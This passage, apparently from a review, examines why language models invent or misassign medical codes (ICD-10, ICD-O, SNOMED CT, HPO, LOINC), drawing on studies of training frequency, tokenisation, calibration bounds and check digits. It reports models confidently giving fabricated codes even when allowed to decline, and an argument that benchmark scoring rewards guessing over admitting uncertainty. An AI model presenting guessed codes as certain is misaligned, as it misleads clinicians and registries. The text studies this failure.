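Even a word's frequency in clinical notes may be a poor guide to its frequency in training data. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) compared how often 100 abbreviations occur in an American hospital's discharge notes and in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The rank correlation was only 0.15, too low to distinguish from chance with 100 abbreviations. AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appears 10,766 times in the notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. Of the models tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could expand it. On another set of abbreviations, the correlation between frequency in the training text and accuracy was 0.56 to 0.72.

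Abbreviations are not codes, so this supports the frequency explanation only by analogy. A direct test for SNOMED CT would be to count how often each identifier, or better, each identifier with its name, appears in a training collection such as Dolma, and compare the counts with the errors of a model trained on it. Born and colleagues did not do this, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

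*Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* uses a different measure, how often ICD codes appear in hospital records, and reports that several models named common codes correctly and rare ones incorrectly. It supports this with a few examples and reports no correlation. The examples are also unreliable. The paper describes W56.01 as "struck by sea lion", but in the American list the code means a dolphin bite.

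### What frequency does not explain

Gene symbols are the clearest exception in Do and colleagues' results. GPT-4 got 95% of them right, and accuracy did not depend on the count. It found more than twice as many gene symbols as accession numbers, although the two sets covered almost the same proteins. Do and colleagues suggest that gene symbols have become something like words, which a model can connect with a name through their meaning.

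But gene symbols are also about 400 times as common as accession numbers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of meaning from that of frequency. Even the rarest groups of symbols averaged more than 100 appearances, far above the average for any of the opaque identifiers. Nearly all the symbols may be common enough to memorise, and a correlation might appear if the test included symbols with only one or two appearances. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) offers some separate evidence that meaning matters. After fine-tuning, a model improved on gene symbols it had not seen in that training, but hardly at all on new HPO and GO identifiers.

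Most of GPT-4's correct answers were for less common identifiers. Using identifier counts alone, Do and colleagues picked out 462 HPO terms that GPT-4 was likely to get right, and it got 57% of them right. It got only 7% of the other 18,338 right, but that is more than 1,200 correct answers, about five times as many as in the first group. Many of these identifiers hardly appear in PubMed Central. GPT-4 may have learned them from disease databases or web copies of the ontology, which PubMed Central doesn't cover.

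The effect of leading zeros is harder to interpret. About a third of HPO identifiers begin with 000, and models found these more often, but the same feature made almost no difference in GO. Hier and colleagues suspect that the models' tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split such numbers in a more regular way. Age may also explain the effect. If low serial numbers mostly belong to HPO's older terms, those pairs of terms and identifiers have had more time to spread across the web, including to places the other predictors don't measure. A test could compare old and new terms with the same number of leading zeros.

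### Whether the answer changes

Someone who uses a model usually can't look up how common a code was in its training text. Bombieri and colleagues therefore tried to detect memorisation from the answers alone. They took 20 concepts from each of the 50 frequency groups and asked for each identifier repeatedly in three ways: ten times with the same prompt at temperature 0, once at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and once in each of five languages. For each concept they computed

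prediction invariance = 1 − (U − 1) ÷ (M − 1)

where M is the number of times they asked and U is the number of different answers. If a model gives three different identifiers across the eleven temperatures, its invariance is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that never repeats itself scores 0.

Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 did not show which identifiers a model had memorised, because the models nearly always gave the same identifier again, whether it was right or wrong. Changing the temperature worked much better. For GPT-3.5, average invariance across the groups (how consistently the model gave the same identifier) correlated with accuracy at 0.95 on GO and 0.87 on ICD-10. When the language was changed instead, the correlations were 0.85 on GO and 0.77 on ICD-10. Correlations were lower for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia, but still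 significant.

This is probably because a model that has memorised an identifier gives nearly all the probability at each step to one option, so raising the temperature rarely changes the answer. When the model is unsure, it spreads the probability over several digits and its answers vary. Checking for this variation could help find codes that are valid but wrong, which pass every lookup. But as with web frequency, the correlations are between group averages, here of only 20 concepts each. A registry that wanted to send unstable answers to a person would first have to measure how often individual stable answers are wrong.

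### From code to name and back

A model that can give the code for a name often cannot give the name for that code. Pericharla and colleagues tested both directions in three systems, using 200 training pairs from each, drawn evenly from common and rare identifiers, and further unseen pairs for validation. Achananuparp and Lim also tested both directions for every occupation in O*NET-SOC, with seven models and one worked example in each prompt.

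| System | Model | Right code for a name | Right name for a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| GO | GPT-4o | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Gene symbols | GPT-4o | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| O*NET-SOC | GPT-4o | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| O*NET-SOC | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4% | 55.5% |
| O*NET-SOC | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5% | 29.2% |
| O*NET-SOC | Mistral Small | 21.9% | 0.4% |
| O*NET-SOC | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0% | 0.2% |

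Models did better going from name to code than from code to name in every row, as did the two O*NET-SOC models that the table leaves out. One reason may be that texts usually give the name before the code, and models often fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it. Scoring may also contribute, because both studies required an exact match, and a model can describe a protein or an occupation accurately in different words, whereas a code has only one correct spelling. When Achananuparp and Lim supplied the first half of the title, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score for names rose from 0.2% to 55%, although half a title also gives away much of the answer.

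Supplying the first half of the code helped much less. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 10% to 16%, and GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 87%. The first half of an O*NET-SOC code contains the broad group, which the models could mostly give without help. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 73% of the time when asked for only the first two digits, but it lacked the part that identifies a single occupation.

GPT-4o's 91% on O*NET-SOC is about ten times its score on HPO. O*NET-SOC has far fewer codes, and their digits follow a hierarchy, so there is less to memorise. Its codes may also be more common on the web, but Achananuparp and Lim did not count how often they appear there, so their study can't show how much frequency contributes.

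*Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* tested models on ICD in January 2024, but only by giving them codes and asking for the names. Five of the eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, named every ICD chapter correctly. They did better on lists of codes from a single chapter in order than on shuffled lists, possibly because the neighbouring codes revealed the subject. The score measures similarity of wording, so it rewards a description that is roughly right. In a sample of the answers, four models identified C40.22, cancer of the long bones of the left leg, as a cancer but got the site wrong. GPT-4 answered the short bones of the left leg, Claude 3 the lung, GPT-3.5 the liver and Gemini the eyelid.

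### Telling real codes from fake ones

Recognising a code is easier than producing one, at least when all the options are real. Achananuparp and Lim gave models five O*NET-SOC codes for each title: the right one, two wrong ones from the same major group and two from other groups. Llama 3 8B, which produced the right code unaided only 8% of the time, chose it 58% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and a model that could identify only the major group could rule out two options and reach 33%. So Llama had evidently learned something about many codes that it could not produce unaided.

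Rejecting a fake code is a different task, because there is no right answer to compare it with. When the ICD study asked models to give names for only the real codes in a mixed list, GPT-4 left out 36% of the fake ones, and the other seven models left out none. When asked directly which codes were fake, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 found 45% and the others at most 27%. GPT-3.5 could therefore identify some fake codes when asked to find them, but it made up names for all of them when asked to name the real ones.

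This experiment is weak evidence of how large the problem is. Nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test contained only about 11 fake codes. The score also counts only the fakes a model caught, so a model that called every code fake would have scored 100%. A better test would use several hundred codes, half of them real, and also report how many real codes the model rejects.

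## How a half-known code becomes an invented one

Every American code for lung cancer begins with C34, so those three characters appear in a model's training text far more often than any one complete lung cancer code. The model therefore tends to predict the beginning of a code with more confidence than the end. It still has to write an ending, and the resulting code may not be in any catalogue.

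### A worked example

Suppose an American hospital asks for the ICD-10-CM code for an adenocarcinoma of the middle lobe of the right lung. Most lung cancer codes have a fifth character for the side. C34.11, for example, is for the upper lobe of the right lung and C34.12 is for the upper lobe of the left. The middle lobe is an exception because only the right lung has one. Its code stops at C34.2, and C34.21 does not exist.

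The table follows a model that writes this code piece by piece. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Possible continuations |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | C34 (0.95), other categories (0.05) |
| C34. | 2 (0.70), 1 (0.15), 3 (0.10), 9 (0.05) |
| C34.2 | 1 (0.55), end of the code (0.40), 0 (0.03), 2 (0.02) |

The 1 in the last row is a reasonable guess. The other five lung subcategories all take a fifth character, 1 means the right side in each of them, and the request mentions the right lung. A model that has learned this pattern but not that C34.2 is an exception will assign its highest probability to the nonexistent code C34.21 (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.37), ahead of the correct C34.2 (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.27).

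Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the 0.55 and 0.40 in the last row become about 0.83 and 0.17, and the earlier choices become almost certain. The model would write C34.21 about 83% of the time instead of 37%.

The model is also unlikely to abandon a code partway through. In training text, writers almost never stop after "C34.2" to say they don't know the rest, so the model gives that continuation almost no probability. A model that declines to give a code will usually do so before the first character, but its uncertainty is about the later ones.

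### Where the errors fall in 27,000 codes

The largest test of this kind, by Soroush and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023. They took every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had billed in a year: 7,697 from ICD-9-CM, 15,950 from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from CPT, the American system for medical procedures. They set the temperature to 0.2, gave four models each code's description and asked for the code. They called a code fabricated if it was missing from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large collection of medical vocabularies.

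The study reports fabricated codes as a share of wrong answers. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of ICD-10-CM queries wrong, and 18.5% of those wrong answers were fabricated codes, so about 12% of all queries produced a fabricated code. The other figures in the table are converted in the same way.

| Model | ICD-9-CM: right | ICD-9-CM: fabricated | ICD-10-CM: right | ICD-10-CM: fabricated | CPT: right | CPT: fabricated |
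|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 2% | 33.9% | 12% | 49.8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 3% | 18.2% | 14% | 31.9% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 10% | 4.8% | 36% | 11.4% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 45% | 1.5% | 30% | 2.6% | 44% |

Another 12.7% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers were real codes that a hospital cannot bill. Counting these as invalid too raises the model's invalid rate from 12% to about 21% of all queries.

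At least the first three characters, which give the category, were right in 86.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes. The correct part ended after three characters in 42% of the wrong codes, after four in 30%, and after five in 12%. Counting the fully correct answers too, GPT-4 found the category for about 91% of the descriptions but the whole code for only 34%. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in ICD-10-CM coding, with most near misses in the last level of the hierarchy or the one above it.

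These figures cover all wrong codes, including real ones, and Soroush and colleagues do not report them separately for fabricated codes. However, only 13.5% of GPT-4's wrong codes had fewer than three correct characters, while 18.5% were fabricated. Even if all the codes in the first group were fabricated, at least a quarter of the fabricated codes must have had the right category. The true share is probably much higher.

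A model can also end a code too early or too late. More than a third of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes had the wrong length, compared with under 2% for CPT, where every code has five characters. A code cut short is often a real heading rather than an invented code. This may be why Llama 2 fabricated fewer ICD-10-CM codes than Gemini Pro, even though it found the right category for only about 30% of the descriptions, against 57% for Gemini Pro. Of Llama 2's wrong answers, 35% were real codes too vague to bill.

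Longer codes had lower accuracy, and in ICD-10-CM length was the strongest of the three predictors the study examined. Some of this is because each added character is another chance for error. If a model gets each character after the three-character category right 80% of the time, it will complete a four-character code correctly 80% of the time but a seven-character code only 41% of the time. But longer codes also tend to be rarer, and the study looked at each predictor separately, so its results don't isolate the effect of length.

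For ICD-9-CM and CPT, the strongest predictor was how often the hospitals had used the code. Soroush and colleagues also drew a sample of 200 codes from each system, weighted toward common codes. GPT-4 got 75.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes in this sample right and fabricated only about 3.5% of its answers.

The models gave some wrong codes repeatedly. In ICD-10-CM, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its wrong codes 94 times on average and GPT-4 fewer than four times. In CPT, the most repeated wrong code for nearly all the models was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. The researchers found no pattern in the repeated codes. The repetition may occur because a model with little information about a description produces the continuation that is most probable in general, which would be the same for many descriptions.

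In an earlier pilot, GPT-4 invented codes most often for a system in which almost every character is a separate choice. *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating International Classification of Diseases Billing Codes* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2023) included 100 codes from ICD-10-PCS, the American system for hospital procedures. These codes have seven characters, each with its own meaning, such as the body part or the surgical approach, and only certain combinations are allowed. GPT-4 got none of them right, and 61% of its answers were codes that do not exist, compared with 20% for ICD-10-CM and 2% for ICD-9-CM. Thirty per cent of its ICD-10-PCS answers were still similar in meaning to the right code.

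In both studies, the models coded from official descriptions, which is easier than coding from a doctor's notes. Performance in practice could be worse, according to Mount Sinai's press release on the larger study.

### Whether tokens are to blame

Soroush and colleagues attribute part of the problem to tokenisation. A tokeniser splits text into pieces based on how often sequences of characters occur, regardless of meaning. According to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "girlfriend" into "girl" and "friend" but leaves "measurement" whole.

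The tokens that make up a code may not match the levels of its hierarchy. The tokenizer that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 share keeps up to three digits together, so it splits C34.11 into "C", "34", "." and "11". The last token combines the lobe with the side. Nothing in the tokens "11" and "12" shows that both stand for the upper lobe, so the model has to learn this from examples.

If this explanation is right, splitting codes into single characters should reduce errors even if the model sees no additional examples. Codes whose tokens match the hierarchy should also be easier for the model than other codes of the same length and frequency. The cleanest experiment would train the same model twice on the same text, changing only how the tokenizer splits codes, and compare how often each version produces nonexistent codes.

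No experiment on medical codes appears to have done this. The survey *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) repeats the explanation but cites earlier work for it. *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* (2025) describes a tokenizer built for more than 600,000 medical codes, but its evaluations, in models of health records and in medical question answering, don't measure how often a model would invent codes. The nearest thing to evidence is the leading-zero effect that Hier and colleagues found in HPO, but the age of the identifiers could also explain it.

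Tokenisation can't be the whole cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 split codes identically, yet GPT-4 got almost twice as many ICD-10-CM codes right. A different split also wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake in the worked example. If "21" were a single token, the model would choose between "2" and "21" and could still pick the wrong one.

Models can also write valid codes when they don't have to remember them. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, the prompt included candidate codes from a search engine, and the rate of invented codes fell to almost zero for most of the 33 models, even though their tokenizers hadn't changed. Tokenisation may still contribute to the problem, because awkward splits could make codes harder to memorise without making them harder to copy.

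Tokens do seem to cause errors in letter counting. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Spelling out C34.21 would help much less, because the characters don't show whether the code is in the catalogue.

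Developers can avoid the problem without knowing its cause. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a model wrote short descriptions of procedures, and a program matched them to entries in the CPT catalogue. The paper's stated reason is that models tend to hallucinate raw codes.

### Why training produces wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model often doesn't indicate that it is unsure of a code. They start with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Their argument links writing correct answers to the simpler task of recognising them.

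Imagine a mixture in which half the answers are correct and half are random wrong ones. The task is to label each answer correct or wrong. Any language model can do this if a program reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer and labels it correct when the probability is above a threshold, set at 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that

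share of wrong answers written ≥ 2 × share of answers mislabelled − (number of correct answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and how often such answers occur in its training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its training error by scaling those probabilities up or down. The middle term is also tiny when a question has one correct answer and thousands of wrong ones. When both terms are small, a model that mislabels 10% of the mixture will get at least about 20% of its own answers wrong.

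In this argument, a "valid" answer is a correct one. For an upper-lobe tumour, the real code C34.3 is as much an error as the nonexistent C34.5, and the bound does not give the proportion of each kind of error.

If every listed code counts as correct, the same inequality gives a lower bound on how often a model writes codes that don't exist. The bound depends on the ratio of listed codes to unlisted strings. In ICD-O topography, that ratio is between 0.7 and 1. Even random labelling is wrong only half the time, so the bound can't rise above about 0.3 and may be close to zero. In HPO the ratio is only 0.002, so a well-calibrated model that can't tell listed HPO numbers from random ones must write many that don't exist.

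Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. The idea comes from a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in the sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A model can only guess at those. With N training examples and at least 99% probability,

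share of wrong answers ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (smallest number of possible wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Suppose 20% of the examples are singletons and both δ and the second term are negligible. With 100 million examples, the model must get at least about 18.5% of answers wrong. With one million, the correction for sample size is much larger, so the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

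This theory fits opaque identifiers such as HPO numbers fairly well, but it fits ICD-10 less well because a model can work out part of a rare code from its neighbours. The model may therefore make fewer errors than the singleton rate implies, although the same reasoning can produce invalid codes such as C34.21. None of the code studies measured a singleton rate, so the theory explains why errors should occur but doesn't predict the 12% in Soroush and colleagues' results. Their test also asked for each code once, however rare, whereas the bound assumes that each question is as common in the test as in training.

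The argument does not cover retired codes. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that in the framework this work grew from, a fact is whatever the source documents contain. By that definition, the withdrawn code Z68.1 remains a fact as long as the documents include it.

The bounds apply to calibrated models that have only been pretrained, and they don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed database of questions and answers could answer those questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it is a poor model of ordinary text, so pretraining would not produce it.

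### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, could teach it to decline when it is unsure of a code. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that assigns a code a 37% chance of being right would average 0.37 points for writing it and zero for declining, so it should always guess.

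Exact accuracy has the same effect in coding studies, and it also gives no credit for partial answers. A model that knows only that a tumour is in the lung could honestly answer C34, but this would score no better than C34.21. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model bluffing about a birthday tends to give a specific date instead of "sometime in autumn". Accuracy among valid answers has the opposite effect, because a model could raise its score by declining whenever it was unsure.

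The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point. With its 34% accuracy on ICD-10-CM, GPT-4 would average about −0.32 points per question, so it would score higher by declining every question. It would score highest by answering only where its confidence was above 50%.

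Kalai and colleagues support this part of their case with a short proof and the review of benchmarks. They did not test whether models trained under different scoring rules guess less, so it is still uncertain how much of the problem comes from scoring.

The prompts in coding studies don't encourage models to decline either. Hier and colleagues told the models to return only the code, in the format HP:1234567, and the 2023 pilot asked for a table of codes. Permission to decline might reduce the number of invented codes, but it isn't always enough. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Gemini and Claude regularly warned users about their limits, but both still made up names for all the fake codes.

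### Familiar diseases with unfamiliar codes

Models do decline some questions, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four subjects.

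When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the 2-billion-parameter model declined nearly all of 100 questions. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the feature for known names. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

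Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features makes the model reply that it lacks information. Features for familiar names suppress that reply, and the model answers. When a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, these features sometimes suppress the reply by mistake, and the model invents a plausible answer.

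This could explain why models rarely decline to give codes. Lung cancer is very familiar, so a request for its code might suppress the default refusal even if the model has not memorised the code. The mismatch would be greatest in HPO, because its names are common and its identifiers are rare. This is only an inference, since neither study tested codes and no direct test seems to exist. If it is right, models should decline more often for obscure diseases than for well-known diseases with equally rare codes.

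Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered. Given one right and one wrong answer, the value of a single feature just before each answer began could be used to pick the right one about 73% of the time. So the model had some internal sign of a coming error and answered anyway. If models have a similar signal for codes, software could use it to send doubtful codes to a person for review, including codes that are valid but wrong.

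## Mixing codes from similar systems, editions and versions

A model that only partly knows a code sometimes fills in the rest from a different system, and occasionally it takes the whole code from one. Tumour coding is a clear example because ICD-O uses two kinds of code for each tumour and shares many of its code strings with ICD-10.

### Strings that merge two kinds of code

When Lenz and colleagues asked models for ICD-O topography (site) codes, most of the invalid answers were morphology (tissue) codes or strings that merged the two kinds of code. In the constructed example C34.1/3, the site code for the upper lobe of the lung (C34.1) is followed by /3, the ending that marks a malignant tumour in morphology codes such as 8140/3.

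Tumour documents often print the two codes together. The coding manual, WHO's *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology* (2013), gives the code for a poorly differentiated squamous cell carcinoma of the upper lobe as C34.1 8070/33, where the final 3 is the grade. A model trained on such text could learn that a slash and a digit tend to follow a topography code. That might explain the merged strings, but no study appears to have tested this explanation.

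Lenz and colleagues think the models did worse on ICD-O topography than on ICD-10 because they had less exposure to ICD-O. They point out that ICD-O topography should be easier, since it has fewer categories than the tumour chapter of ICD-10 (70 against 136). Vague diagnosis texts explain only part of the gap, because many errors remained even when the text contained everything needed to assign the code.

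They could not test this explanation directly because nobody outside the companies knows how much ICD-O text the models saw in pretraining. Their fine-tuning data also had about twelve times as many questions on ICD-10 codes as on ICD-O topography, so they could not separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in the fine-tuned models. But the merged strings were already common before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data can't have caused those.

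The invalid rates only partly support the explanation. Before fine-tuning, three of the eight models gave clearly more invalid answers for ICD-O than for ICD-10: Llama 3.1 8B (43% against 5%), Qwen3-32B (22% against 4%) and Qwen3-8B (9% against 3%). In the other five, the ICD-O rate was about the same or lower. Five worked examples in the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's invalid ICD-O answers to under 5% but barely changed its exact accuracy. Much of that model's trouble therefore came from not knowing what kind of answer to give, which a few examples can show, and not only from not knowing the codes.

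### Wrong-system codes that fit the format

Software catches C34.1/3 easily because of the slash. Other mix-ups between ICD-10 and ICD-O look normal. In ICD-10, a melanoma on the skin of the abdomen is C43.5. NHS's *Chapter II*, a British online copy of the tumour chapter, lists that code as melanoma of the trunk. WHO's manual omits C43 from ICD-O topography and puts the same tumour under C44.5.

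The table shows what happens if a model gives the ICD-10 code when the request is for ICD-O topography.

| Tumour | ICD-10 | ICD-O topography | What a check of the ICD-10 code finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma of the abdominal skin | C43.5 | C44.5 | Right format and range, but not in the list |
| Cancer of the spleen | C26.1 | C42.2 | Right format and range, but not in the list |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | C91.1 | C42.1 | Outside the range C00.0 to C80.9 |
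| Mantle cell lymphoma of the stomach | C83.1 | C16.9 | Outside the range C00.0 to C80.9 |

C77 is worse because it means different things in the two systems. In ICD-O it means that the tumour's site is the lymph nodes, so most lymphomas get this code. In ICD-10 it mainly means cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes from elsewhere. If a model is asked for the ICD-10 code for a lymphoma and gives a C77 code, the code passes a lookup in the ICD-10 catalogue, and the database records a metastasis.

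This kind of error could matter a lot in Lenz and colleagues' German test data, where melanomas of the skin made up 14% of the diagnoses. A model that answered C43 to every ICD-O question about these melanomas would lose up to 14 percentage points of both exact and partial accuracy, but a pattern match would count all those answers as valid.

The results hint that something like this happened. Even after fine-tuning, the median exact accuracy for ICD-O's skin category was only 32%, while the models did relatively well on skin tumours in ICD-10, which requires much the same information about the site. But melanomas were only about 39% of the ICD-O skin cases, so a model that got only those wrong would still score about 61%, and other errors must have been common too. Counting the C43 answers would show how much of the loss came from ICD-10, but the study does not report that count.

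### SNOMED CT codes for hospital summaries

Born and colleagues' study of SNOMED CT provides the most detailed evidence on mixed-up codes. It uses 272 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records. The researchers used 204 of them to train a conventional system and kept 68 for testing. The test summaries contain 24,087 phrases with a SNOMED CT code attached.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 coded the summaries in four settings:

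- **Marked phrases:** The prompt listed the phrases to code, in batches of 50.
- **End-to-end:** The model found the phrases itself and gave their exact character positions as well as their codes.
- **Mention:** The model found the phrases and, instead of counting characters, stated which occurrence of each phrase it meant.
- **Retrieval:** The model chose from codes that a search had found, which nearly eliminated nonexistent ones.

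The table covers the three settings without retrieval. The last three columns count each distinct identifier once, however often a model produced it.

| Setting | Model | Nonexistent, all outputs | Nonexistent, distinct | Malformed, distinct | Retired, distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked phrases | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| Marked phrases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 34.1% | 4.5% |
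| Marked phrases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 4.0% |
| End-to-end | GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| End-to-end | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 41.6% | 4.3% |
| End-to-end | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 3.6% |
| Mention | GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 4.6% |
| Mention | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 4.7% |
| Mention | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 34.1% | 4.3% |

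Born and colleagues call it paradoxical that all three models invented more identifiers when the phrases were marked than in the mention setting. The difference between the prompts could explain this. With marked phrases, the model had to give a numeric code for every phrase on the list, but in the mention setting it could skip phrases, and the models missed between 45% and 68% of them. If they tended to skip the phrases they couldn't code, they had fewer occasions to invent an identifier.

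The end-to-end prompt let models answer 000000000 when they were uncertain. They still invented codes at rates similar to those for marked phrases, so the option to decline doesn't seem to have helped much, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

### Blood tests and LOINC

Abbreviations for blood measurements caused the most errors. With marked phrases, MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, which all describe red blood cells, were among the five phrases that most often led to nonexistent codes for all three models. The other was the anion gap for both Claude models and the white cell count for GPT-5.2.

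These phrases do have SNOMED CT codes. The anion gap, for example, is 271057005 in the test data. In every setting, at least half of the 100 phrases that most often led to invented codes had a code in the test data, so the models invented codes even where real ones existed. How often a phrase occurred made no measurable difference.

When the Claude models failed on these phrases, they mostly wrote numbers that resembled SNOMED CT identifiers, or gave retired ones. GPT-5.2 more often gave LOINC codes instead. For MCV, it gave 787-2, which is a correct code for the phrase in LOINC but not in SNOMED CT.

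The study doesn't report how many of the nonexistent identifiers were LOINC codes, but the errors in their partition identifiers offer a clue. The partition identifier is the two digits before the last one in a SNOMED CT code, and it shows what type of thing the code identifies. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 27% of its invented codes in the mention setting and about 4% with marked phrases, while such errors were rare in the other settings. A LOINC code would usually produce this error, since it has no partition identifier and its digits would match a valid one only by chance. If many of the 27% were LOINC codes, a large share of the codes that the study counts as fabricated in that setting were real codes from the wrong system.

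Models also invented codes slightly more often for specific concepts than for general ones. The correlation with a concept's depth in the SNOMED CT hierarchy was 0.09 on average and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smallest of the three models according to the study. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Born and colleagues suggest that general concepts appear more often in training text.

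### Extensions and retired codes

All three models mixed codes from the international release with codes from extensions. The number of different extensions depended on the setting.

| Model | Marked phrases | End-to-end | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Of Claude Opus 4.6's two extensions with marked phrases, one belongs to the British National Health Service and the other to Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. The models also invented about a dozen extensions, such as 3000119, which is not in the official register of organisations that may issue codes.

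These counts show that the models mixed sources, but not how many of the codes were unusable. A code's namespace shows which organisation issued it. The release files separately record which organisation maintains it, in what SNOMED International calls a module. A code that Kaiser Permanente issued may therefore be a valid part of the American edition. To check, a program has to look the code up in the release, because the namespace in its digits isn't enough. The study also counts extensions, not codes, so one British code adds as much to the count as a hundred would.

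Retired codes made up 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct identifiers, a total that includes identifiers that don't exist. Among the identifiers that do exist, about 6% to 8% were retired.

The share of retired codes hardly changed between models and settings, while the share of nonexistent codes ranged from 19% to 55%. This suggests that the two errors have different causes. Born and colleagues attribute the retired codes to training text that gives a code without its release. A model trained on many old documents containing the code then has no indication that editors later withdrew it. This is plausible, but Born and colleagues did not compare how often the retired codes and their replacements appear in training text.

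### What the check digits show

If a model made up a SNOMED CT identifier and chose the check digit at random, that digit would be wrong 90% of the time. The failure rate in the study was higher, with 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent identifiers breaking a format rule (the malformed share divided by the nonexistent share in the first table of results). In most settings, nearly all of these had a wrong check digit.

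The models therefore show no sign of calculating the check digit, which would make their invented identifiers pass. But that alone does not explain why the failure rate is above 90%.

Many of the identifiers may be real ones with a small mistake. The Verhoeff algorithm used for the check digit catches every change to a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits, so if a model reproduces a real identifier with one wrong digit, the result always fails the check. According to SNOMED International, the algorithm detects more of the common typing errors than two well-known alternatives.

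Alternatively, the models may be guessing in a range where most numbers are taken. An eight-digit concept identifier has five digits for the item number, which allows 90,000 item numbers. Suppose 80% of them are in use and a model picks both the item number and the last digit at random. Out of 100 guesses, 90 fail the check. Of the 10 that pass, 8 are real codes and 2 are well formed but nonexistent. So 90 of the 92 nonexistent identifiers, or 98%, would fail the check even without any near misses.

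Researchers could compare each invented identifier with the correct one for the same phrase. If most differ by a single digit, the models nearly remembered the right code. If they are no closer than randomly chosen identifiers, the models were guessing. Born and colleagues have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

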